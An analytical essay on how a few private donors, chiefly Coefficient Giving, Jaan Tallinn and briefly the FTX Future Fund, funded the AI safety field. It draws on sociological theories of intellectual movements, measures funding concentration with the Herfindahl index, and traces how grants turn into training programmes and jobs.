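# Philanthropic patronage of the AI safety movement: how a few donors paid for the field, and what the FTX collapse showed

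## What movement theory says about jobs, prestige and organisation

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The term excludes the wider study of AI ethics. Much of the movement's early support came from a few private sources: Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025); the investor Jaan Tallinn; and, for nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund. Such support is a form of patronage, in which private donors pay for research and choose the recipients themselves or through advisers.

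Many of these donors and their advisers came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. They compare causes and try to send money where it will achieve the most. A donor who reasons this way has no prior loyalty to a discipline or a university, and may well pay for work that no department has asked for.

The sociological paper *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) sets out to explain when such movements emerge, gain prestige and reach some institutional stability. Jobs, money and reputation play a large part in the theory. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the field. Resistance is essential to the definition because people whose ideas nobody disputes don't need a movement.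 Resistance also makes every such movement political in a modest sense, because its members want posts, attention and money distributed differently and have to organise to achieve that. Some movements apply a new theory or method to an established topic, while others, including AI safety, press for work on a topic the field has neglected.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers have complaints about what they see as the main tendencies of their field.
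- It is more likely to succeed when structural conditions give it access to key resources.
- It is more likely to succeed the better its access to places where members can meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments.
- Its success depends on how well its members frame their ideas to match the concerns of people already in the field.

Patronage is most relevant to the proposition about resources, but a donor who pays for a conference or retreat is also paying for access to recruits.

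### What the resources do

Members of a movement already have classes to teach, papers to publish and grants to apply for, and a contested programme adds work and risk to their careers. Someone also has to coordinate them. Frickel and Gross use the term "opportunity structure" for the resources that conditions make available to a movement. Members can change this structure somewhat, but mostly they have to accept it. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, lists money and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental resources, and divides the opportunity structure into employment, intellectual prestige and organisational resources.

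Employment lets people work on the programme for years at a time. Most jobs for intellectuals are in universities, so a movement's prospects rise and fall with those of higher education. A shortage of academic jobs breeds dissent, which helps a movement find supporters, but it also leaves fewer posts for them. Frickel and Gross still expect a movement to succeed only if its members eventually hold secure academic posts.

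Their other propositions suggest why. Established scholars have the freedom and resources to act on a grievance, whereas younger scholars, even well-connected ones, are still exposed to pressure from the field. A tenured professor can pursue an unpopular question for a decade without anyone having to renew the funding. The post also gives its holder influence over others. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, writes in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, on his blog Understanding Society, that an advocate with an influential position in a department or laboratory can mobilise other scholars from there. Professors also supervise doctoral students, some of whom become professors. A grant can pay the same salary for two years, but when it ends there may be no secure post, influence or students to carry on the work.

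Prestige matters because scholars work for reputation as well as pay. A movement that helps its members gain or regain standing will attract people more easily than one that damages their reputation. Only a few intellectual positions can get enough attention at once, so rival movements compete, although a gain for one is not always a loss for another. If a single group monopolises prestige, its competitors may struggle to survive.

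Jobs and prestige also reinforce each other. Linköping University's project *The origins of new disciplines in biology* followed 22 areas of biological research in Britain, Germany and the United States from 1750 to the twentieth century. The researchers found that both scientists and bureaucrats judged a field's future value mainly by success in the academic labour market. Attention, resources and prestige then went to areas where competition was already most intense. Biology in that period differs greatly from AI research, but if the pattern holds more generally, a young field outside the universities is at a disadvantage because it lacks the signal others use to decide whether to take it seriously.

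Frickel and Gross use "organisational resources" to mean departments, channels of communication, institutions and the personal networks that scholars call invisible colleges. Members use these to coordinate with each other and to reach people outside science. Less eminent members do much of this work by running conferences, editing journals and carrying out the routine research that gradually makes a programme look respectable. Departments are especially important because they pass a movement's identity and culture on to newcomers. Movements start more easily in fields where people work independently, but a more collective style of research helps them settle into permanent institutions.

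Some evidence from outside the theory fits its claim that money and senior posts speed up a new field. Jappe and Heinze (2016) examined how universities in Germany and the United States responded to two breakthroughs, the scanning tunnelling microscope and the carbon molecules known as buckminsterfullerenes. Universities with growing budgets and a high number of professors on their scientific staff were among the early adopters, while those with stagnating budgets and a low share of professors mostly came to the work late. The study is less informative about resistance, since these were acknowledged breakthroughs and nobody needed a movement to defend them.

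### Resources and autonomy

According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross define an opportunity structure by weighing the resources available to a movement against its autonomy from those resources. Measuring one therefore requires looking at the terms attached to jobs and funding as well as the amounts.

Suppose that two movements each receive $10 million a year. One gets its money from twenty universities and public agencies, none of which provides more than a tenth. The other gets $8 million from a single donor who reviews every grant annually. They can hire the same number of people this year. But members of the second movement have to think about what one person will want to fund next year, and if that person leaves they lose four-fifths of their income at once. (The figures are invented, and splitting autonomy into freedom of choice and safety from withdrawal is an interpretation of the definition.)

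Universities restrict autonomy too. A hiring committee can reject a candidate because their research programme is unorthodox, and movements that face resistance normally have this problem. A private donor can free researchers from the judgement of their discipline but make them dependent on the donor's judgement instead. Whether they end up with more autonomy depends on the donor, how many other donors there are, and whether anyone will hire the researchers if the grant ends.

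### The root in resource mobilisation theory

The proposition about resources comes from the study of social movements, and *R5* traces it to Charles Tilly. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) combined his work with that of other scholars into what they called the resource mobilisation approach. American sociologists of the time usually held that movements form when people suffer some deprivation, come to share a belief about its cause, and act. McCarthy and Zald doubted that grievance could explain so much. They were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, provided that the movement is well organised and has the resources of some established elite behind it. On that assumption, scholars need to explain how a movement gathers money and labour.

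McCarthy and Zald took the problem from the economist Mancur Olson. A movement that succeeds produces a collective good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped, so few individuals will contribute unprompted. Somebody has to make contributing easier or pay people to do the work. McCarthy and Zald's example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised older people to campaign for the bill after it was already before Congress. Older people needed money for medical care, but that need did not directly produce the campaign groups.

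McCarthy and Zald separate a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who provide resources. They use the term "conscience constituents" for those who provide resources but would not benefit directly from the movement's success. These supporters tend to have more money than the movement's intended beneficiaries, which leads McCarthy and Zald to several hypotheses. More movement organisations will appear where sympathetic outsiders have more money, however poor the beneficiaries are, because wealthy adherents give an entrepreneur a reason to found one. A larger income allows an organisation to employ more full-time professionals. As organisations grow in number and size, people can make careers by moving between them, even if a particular employer fails.

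McCarthy and Zald also warn that conscience constituents are "fickle", because they care about many things and may have conflicting loyalties. AI safety donors don't fit the category neatly, since they too would benefit from preventing a catastrophe that would affect everyone. But they also care about many causes, and effective altruism comes close to making this a principle. A donor who supports AI safety because it seems to do the most good has a reason to leave once another cause seems to do more.

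McCarthy and Zald expected the least steady income from "isolated constituents", supporters who typically give by post and never meet one another. Such people break no personal loyalty when they switch causes. But a donor who knows the recipients and has followed their work for years would find it harder to leave. The hypothesis therefore should not be applied directly to a handful of very large donors, who are probably less likely to withdraw in any one year but would do far more damage if they did.

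Sociologists have since argued over how much outside money explains. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes one version of the theory in which elite sponsors supply money, organisation and leadership, and another in which the critical resources come from the grassroots. In her reading list for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, Pamela Oliver judges some of the 1977 hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others quite useful. A later survey on the same list treats patronage as one of four ways movements obtain resources, along with producing their own, pooling what their supporters have, and drawing on other organisations.

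### Limits of the theory

Frickel and Gross's propositions all assume that other things are equal. A rich movement can still fail because its members frame their ideas badly or never reach good recruits, and the propositions don't specify how much money would make up for either. Success here means gaining prestige and stability, which a movement can do even if its ideas are false. Frickel's example of an effective movement is organised climate change denial in the United States, which he thinks succeeded "tragically" in blocking policy. If AI safety acquires professorships and institutes, that will show that its members mobilised well, but not that they were right about AI.

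The evidence is also thin for a general theory. Frickel and Gross drew on case studies of failed as well as successful movements, which makes them somewhat less likely to mistake something all movements do for something only successful ones do. But the cases are illustrations, not a systematic sample.

Little has a different objection, which is that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that make success more likely, when what explains an outcome is the mechanism that produces it. They insist that sociologists must specify how a field's surroundings shape a movement, yet in his reading they discuss few concrete mechanisms. He grants that they sketch one for resources, involving the job market, academic organisations and sources of funding. The objection is fair, and it matters for the study of patronage. Even if we know that money helps, only the history of particular grants and organisations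 can show how a grant turns into a post, and whether the post gives its holder any standing among people who never wanted the field to exist.

People in AI safety took an interest in the theory early. In July 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published an interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Muehlhauser presented the four propositions as a starting point that no comprehensive analysis yet supported, and asked who might use such research to solve practical problems. Frickel replied that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for building and sustaining collective action among experts. He thought its most likely users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field, and hoped it might persuade some of them that the best new ideas don't win by themselves. He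 also said that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and asked for studies that compare movements across disciplines and countries.

Some of the later work that Frickel described to Muehlhauser fits AI safety's situation more closely. Mikaila Arthur wanted the theory to give more weight to social movements that push for change in universities from outside. Tom Waidzunas applied the idea of an opportunity structure to experts who produce knowledge beyond the academy. Frickel and Gross expected most of the jobs to be in universities, and both extensions give a larger role to people outside them.

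A private donor can loosen it much further by paying a researcher whom no department would appoint, founding an institute for that researcher to work in, and financing the conference where the results appear. The researcher no longer has to convince a university, but the donor can decline to renew the funding, whereas a university cannot easily take back tenure. Research on other movements also raises the possibility that donors may influence a movement's form and tactics (channelling) or that its agenda may shift towards theirs (capture). The theory leaves open what changes when a few donors supply the jobs, the prestige and the organisations directly.

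## Who has paid for AI safety work, and how concentrated the money is

Private gifts funded the earliest AI safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute, to bring about advanced AI sooner. By 2005 its staff thought advanced AI might do enormous harm, and they shifted the institute's work to preventing that harm. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes the donors of those years as a small group and names the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Thiel also became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

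The first large gift came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. The institute passed the money on to researchers as grants. The $1 billion that Campos and Schiff say Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others gave to OpenAI that year doesn't belong in a total for safety work, because it was a pledge and OpenAI's founders meant to build artificial general intelligence as well as make it safe.

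Open Philanthropy started funding the field in the same year. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, are married. Most of their fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded before he co-founded the software company Asana. Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007.

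Open Philanthropy's yearly giving to technical AI safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI accounts for most of the 2017 increase. Giving reached $81.7 million in 2021, then fell to about $46 million in 2023. Campos and Schiff put the total by then at $330 million. Half of the grants were for roughly $257,000 or less, but the average was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants made up most of the money.

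Such totals are hard to compare. A funder usually counts a grant in the year it commits the money, while the recipient may spend it over several years. One estimate put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, far less than Open Philanthropy alone awarded that year. Different definitions of AI safety probably also explain part of the gap.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, was the other long-standing large donor. He made his fortune from Skype's sale and later technology investments. Since 2019 he has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds. SFF's grants rose from $5.45 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by an online grant platform, lists SFF's grants as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, using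 figures from SFF's homepage. A separate count based on SFF's announcements gives $42.3 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, perhaps because it assigns some grants to different years. Tallinn was still the only funder of the 2025 round, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For part of 2022 the FTX Future Fund was a third large source.

Giving has grown much faster since 2024. That year Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity.

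In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations takes up so much of its grantmakers' time. By September, that giving was on course to nearly triple. The increase, about $650 million, would be larger than all the AI safety giving that Manifund lists for 2025.

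### Measuring the concentration

Manifund's table of 1 November 2026 covers thirteen funders, including Manifund itself. The percentages below are calculated from its dollar figures, with blank entries counted as zero.

| Funder | Whose money | 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected 2026 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
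| OpenAI Foundation | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises, and its own funds | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | – | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
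| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | – | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Donors using its platform | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors to it and its predecessor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
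| **Total** | | **566** | | **1,852** | |

Coefficient gave 72% of the money in 2025 and should give 54% in 2026. The largest share on its own leaves out how the other funders divide the rest. Economists who study concentrated markets therefore use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If n funders each give the same amount, every share is 1/n and the index, H, is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. The effective number of funders, 1/H, is therefore the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. The index falls from 0.541 in 2025 to 0.330 in 2026, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.85 to 3.03. As a rough yardstick, the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the index exceeds 0.18.

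Eight of the funders have a positive figure for 2025, but funding that year is more concentrated than an even split between two. The squared shares sum to 0.541, of which Coefficient's contributes 0.522. Concentration falls in 2026, even though Coefficient more than doubles its giving, because the other funders' combined total in the table grows from $157 million to $852 million.

Much of that growth is a forecast. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological and cyber threats and AI's impact on young people, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since removed. An earlier estimate of about $350 million for Longview came from doubling half a year's growth in a running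 total on its website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Astralis had raised just over $60 million of its $100 million by August.

The 2026 figures depend heavily on those four rows. In a pessimistic case, the OpenAI Foundation makes no AI safety grants before the end of the year, Longview and Macroscopic only repeat their 2025 giving, and Astralis stops at $60 million. Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would then be 74% and the effective number 1.80, so funding would be slightly more concentrated than in 2025. If only the OpenAI Foundation is removed, Coefficient's share is 62% and the effective number is 2.4.

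The estimate for 2025 is firmer, and the possible corrections change it little. Manifund gets its $409 million for Coefficient by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. One list covers global catastrophic risks in general, and some grants appear on neither. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, its share is 69% and the effective number is 2.0. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months. If it gave $20 million of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 70% on Manifund's figures.

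The definition of AI safety affects estimates of the field's size more than estimates of how concentrated its funding is. In 2025 Coefficient gave $157 million to technical AI safety alone, $351 million if security and fieldbuilding are included, and $409 million by Manifund's method. Multi-year grants also inflate the total for 2026. Coefficient's commitments that year include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Both organisations will spend part of that money in later years, when Coefficient might commit much less.

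### Donors behind the vehicles

Each row in the index is a funding vehicle, meaning a fund or foundation that passes on donors' personal wealth. The index counts each vehicle as a separate source of money, even though one donor may fund several.

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million, or 46%, of the $63.13 million in grants recommended in its main round, and Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant process similar to SFF's. For its first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million.

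Crediting those sums to the people who gave them, and all of Coefficient's money to Moskovitz and Tuna, raises the couple's share of expected 2026 giving to 56% and lowers the effective number from 3.03 to 2.87. The change is small because Coefficient is much larger than the other two vehicles.

It can matter much more to a single organisation. Suppose an institute receives $500,000 each from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. Its accounts list three equal funders, but if each grant has the same mix of donors as the vehicle it came from, about 52% of the institute's income comes from Moskovitz and Tuna and another 25% from Tallinn. Because different people chose the three grants, the institute has some protection if one grantmaker has a change of mind, but much less if Moskovitz's wealth falls or his priorities change.

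Counting funding organizations instead of donors can also make the field look more concentrated than it is. Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors also supplied a fifth of its AI safety funding, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the 2025 total would be about 58%, compared with the 72% that passed through Coefficient. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to the donors it advises, so its row also combines money from several people. Astralis says no single donor dominates its pool.

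Some dollars appear in more than one row of the table. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, received an unrestricted three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is passing most of its last $3.7 million to applicants through Lightcone Commons and using the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the table would raise Coefficient's share of the 2026 total only from 54% to 56%.

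### Governments and companies

All thirteen funders are private. A high concentration among philanthropists would matter less if governments were paying for most AI safety work. An analysis published in July 2026 claimed that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, turning a field with one main donor into an international and increasingly governmental one.

The claim rests on a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications, new organisations and policy announcements. The compiler recorded each event's year, primary source, organisation and any amount of money. The main funding total is $763.6 million, from 79 itemised grants. To avoid double counting, the compiler kept this total separate from some donors' annual totals, venture capital, and pledges or budgets that were not grants.

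The dataset's itemised grants total $415 million from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from companies, so governments had not overtaken philanthropy over the whole period. But most of the government money dates from 2023 or later, and it makes up well over half of the roughly $577 million in grants since 2022. Britain provided most of the government money, with $159 million through its AI Security Institute and $74 million through ARIA, its agency for ambitious research. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union provided the rest.

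The claim is probably right for 2023. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its institute, while Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million and SFF gave between $33 million and $42 million. This comparison counts the entire British programme in the year it was announced.

The comparison fails for the later years. The dataset includes only $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient over their entire history. Coefficient committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, 1.5 times the dataset's government total for all years. The compiler worked without these figures and explained that several donors had yet to publish annual totals for 2025 and 2026. The charts therefore show the growth of government programmes but omit much of the growth in private giving.

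The government column also includes some money that is not quite comparable with a grant. Canada's entry is a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Australia's is 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years. The British total includes the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences as well as the government.

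Seventy-nine grants are a small sample. *Announcing Trace* describes Manifund's database of AI safety funding, which then covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants. By November 2026, it had reached $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. But Manifund uses AI to assign most grants to a cause, and fills gaps with guesses where funders don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, Manifund can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

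A generous estimate puts government spending in 2025 at about $232 million. It includes the British institute's annual budget of about £50 million, one year's share of the Canadian and Australian programmes, and the whole of the Alignment Project. It also counts the full value of every other government entry in the dataset, as though the agencies had spent it all that year. Coefficient alone committed $351 million, and the funders in Manifund's table gave $566 million between them. Some national programmes, including those of India and Germany, have no published figure, but they would have to be very large to close the gap. Governments probably led in 2023 and had fallen well behind by 2025.

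AI companies' own spending is harder to measure. The $9 million in the dataset's company column comes from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The compiler left out research that companies do themselves because there was no figure to record. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, but it did not give the promise a dollar value and disbanded the team the following year. A further $268 million of venture capital went to safety and security start-ups, which the dataset keeps separate from the grants because investors expect a return.

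Berger writes that safety staff at the big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If each cost an employer $1 million a year, about 570 of them across the industry would cost as much as the total in Manifund's table for 2025, before counting any computing power. Matching the 2026 total would take about 1,850.

Whether companies employ that many depends on what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and is now a standard way of making commercial systems useful. Company spending almost certainly exceeds all philanthropy if this work is included, but either could be larger if only work meant to prevent severe harm counts.

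Researchers at independent institutes usually can't draw on the safety budgets of companies such as Anthropic without becoming employees, and then the company decides what they work on. Counting company spending would therefore make the field look less dependent on one funder than these researchers are. If companies spent as much on safety in 2026 as all thirteen funders together, Coefficient's share of the combined total would drop from 54% to 27%.

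Some corporate support does reach outsiders. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million research fund in September 2026. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, roughly the size of Lightcone Commons' first round, but institutes can't use computing power to cover salaries.

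## How grants became jobs and organisations

People often enter AI safety through a series of short, privately funded positions. A newcomer may live on a grant while studying the subject, spend a few months in a training programme, and then take a salaried post at a non-profit that depends on the same donors. Some later move to an AI company or a government institute. People can also skip steps, or take another study grant if no post comes up.

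### Grants for changing career

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for many of these first moves. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. According to Manifund, the LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 each. It sometimes made more grants than that. *April 2023*, one of the fund's payout reports (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), counts 327 grants worth $12.16 million in the sixteen months from January 2022, or about 245 a year, averaging $37,000 each. The fund's managers accepted 37% of applications, or half of those that passed a first screening.

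A typical grant was about enough to support one person for several months of study or research. When such a grant runs out, the recipient has no employer and needs a job or another grant. Some of the money had nothing to do with changing career, such as the $200,000 Bergal lists for three people to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform.

BlueDot Impact now makes far more grants, most of them small. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million, all but 27 of them that year. The average was about $7,200. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, while its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel. The total would cover only 457 grants of $20,000, so at least 819 must have been smaller. Few of those could have replaced a salary for more than a few months.

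The LTFF spent at a similar rate in 2022 and early 2023, roughly $9.1 million a year. BlueDot has spread the same sum over five times as many grants, which is probably better for people who want to test their interest than for people who need a year's income.

Coefficient Giving ran its own scheme for career changes until September 2026, when it handed the scheme to BlueDot with a grant to support it. BlueDot's chief executive says the organisation has raised $71 million, more than a third of it from Coefficient's three-year grant. Halcyon Futures supports more expensive moves. It helps to set up new organisations, offers individuals up to $500,000, and claims to have supported 200 career transitions. The FTX Future Fund also gave chosen individuals budgets to award on their own judgement, a practice called regranting. In 2022 they made more than thirty grants for training and career changes,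 of between $1,450 and $175,000.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 because the people running it wanted to stop. It still had money to give, but it was no longer a large source of grants. Its public database lists 20 grants in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026.

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explains the decision to close it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. There were few other AI safety funders in 2017, but several have since set up large programmes for research, policy and career grants. The LTFF's managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Parikh did not want to hire full-time replacements because he thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or building organisations to form deep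 views about either. The LTFF had relied on people who did that work and made grants on the side.

Parikh's other reason was legal. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism to risk, so he found himself deciding what to consider based on what the charity could handle. He calls this a reasonable trade-off for the charity, but not one he wanted to make himself.

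The legal problem matters for anyone entering the field, because career grants almost always go to individuals. Public research funders mostly avoid it by paying a university, which employs the researcher and handles tax and contracts. Mercor's new safety fund also pays only institutions, and a newcomer without an institution can't apply to funders like that.

EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that ran the LTFF, replaced that fund with the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh wanted a new name because he thought the LTFF's record came mostly from particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, took a similar view and declined to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

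The new fund accepts applications at any time from individuals and organisations, and will usually award less than $150,000. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size. By November it had one full-time employee and had published no grants. Lightcone Commons took over most of the LTFF's live applications and may be the larger replacement, since its first round should exceed the LTFF's lifetime total and it can pay individuals and companies. BlueDot is the main successor for career changes.

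### Training programmes

Unlike a grant to study alone, a training programme gives newcomers a supervisor and colleagues. One of the earliest was SERI MATS, which paired promising researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022. That year $490,000 of FTX money, or $4,900 a place, also went towards the ML Safety Scholars Program, which taught up to 100 students machine learning and technical AI safety over nine weeks.

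Donors now give much larger sums. Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety, has received $50 million from Coefficient to fund two years of work. It began by supporting university groups and now also plans to help found new organisations. It doubled in size in six months and expects to double again in the next six.

These programmes give the movement the access to recruits that Frickel and Gross consider important. Participants leave with some research and, ideally, a mentor who can recommend them, but no guarantee of a job. The programmes also depend on grants, so a donor who cut spending across the field would reduce both training places and jobs for people who had just finished training.

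### Salaried posts

By one count from September 2025, the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. The technical list has 70 entries and the non-technical list has 45, but Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, and six organisations, including OpenAI and Epoch AI, are on both.

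This method counts people at recognised safety organisations, so it misses researchers who do similar work under another label. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI complained that many academics and Chinese groups were missing, and said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Other counts were too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on the governance of highly advanced AI. The total is useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

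The technical entries, sorted by employer, give some idea of where the jobs are. About 130 of the 620 people at active organisations were in university groups, 90 were at four large AI companies, and 50 were in British government bodies. Most of the other 350 worked at non-profits and start-ups. The figure for the large AI companies is the least reliable, because it depends on which researchers count as working on safety.

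Donors pay most non-profit salaries, usually through grants of two or three years. Coefficient's recent grants to Kairos and Redwood Research last two years, and those to BlueDot and Epoch AI last three. An employee may have an open-ended contract, but the employer can guarantee the job only for as long as it has funding.

There are probably too few posts for everyone in training. In the compiler's model, technical staff grow by 21% a year, which would add about 130 posts in a year to a base of 620. BlueDot made 1,249 grants in the first ten months of 2026. Many recipients were not looking for a job, some may have received several grants, and hiring has surely sped up since 2025, but the gap is large. EA Funds argues that the field has many courses and fellowships but far too few organisations able to hire people.

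Coefficient Giving describes the opposite shortage, saying there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both accounts could be right if the scarce people are those who can lead a project. Someone who has just finished an eight-week course can't usually start a laboratory, and laboratories can hire only as many juniors as their senior staff can supervise.

Several funders are therefore paying people to found organisations. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 for the first six to twelve months of a new project. In September Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders with grants that start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Coefficient had already approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research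 alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A founder who succeeds at every stage could rely on private donors from the first pilot until the organisation has hundreds of staff.

### Moving to companies and government

People from Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, have moved to both industry and government. Fabien Roger left its technical staff in July 2024 and joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano sat on its board until June 2023, while running another donor-funded non-profit, and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute the following year. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* collects the tax filings that give their departure dates. These two cases don't show how common such moves are.

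When a grant-funded researcher joins a company, the company takes over their salary from the donor, but it may keep their results private. The donor has in effect paid to train someone for a firm that could have afforded to do it. That may still be worth the money to a donor who mainly wants careful people inside the companies, but each move leaves fewer experienced researchers to supervise newcomers elsewhere.

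Non-profits find it hard to compete with AI companies on pay. Redwood's chief scientist earned $315,000 in 2024 and its chief executive $272,000, several times a postdoctoral salary but far below what the companies offer their senior researchers. Coefficient now encourages organisations it funds to raise salaries, and it hopes some company employees will leave to start their own projects.

### The academic route

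A doctorate usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. A postdoctoral post can add one to three years, though some computer scientists skip it, and an American assistant professor then typically waits about six years for a tenure decision. The American route from enrolment to a permanent post therefore takes roughly eleven to fifteen years. On the donor-funded route, a strong candidate could be in a salaried research post within a year. BlueDot takes an average of 12 days to decide on a Career Transition Grant, and an eight-week course might follow within months.

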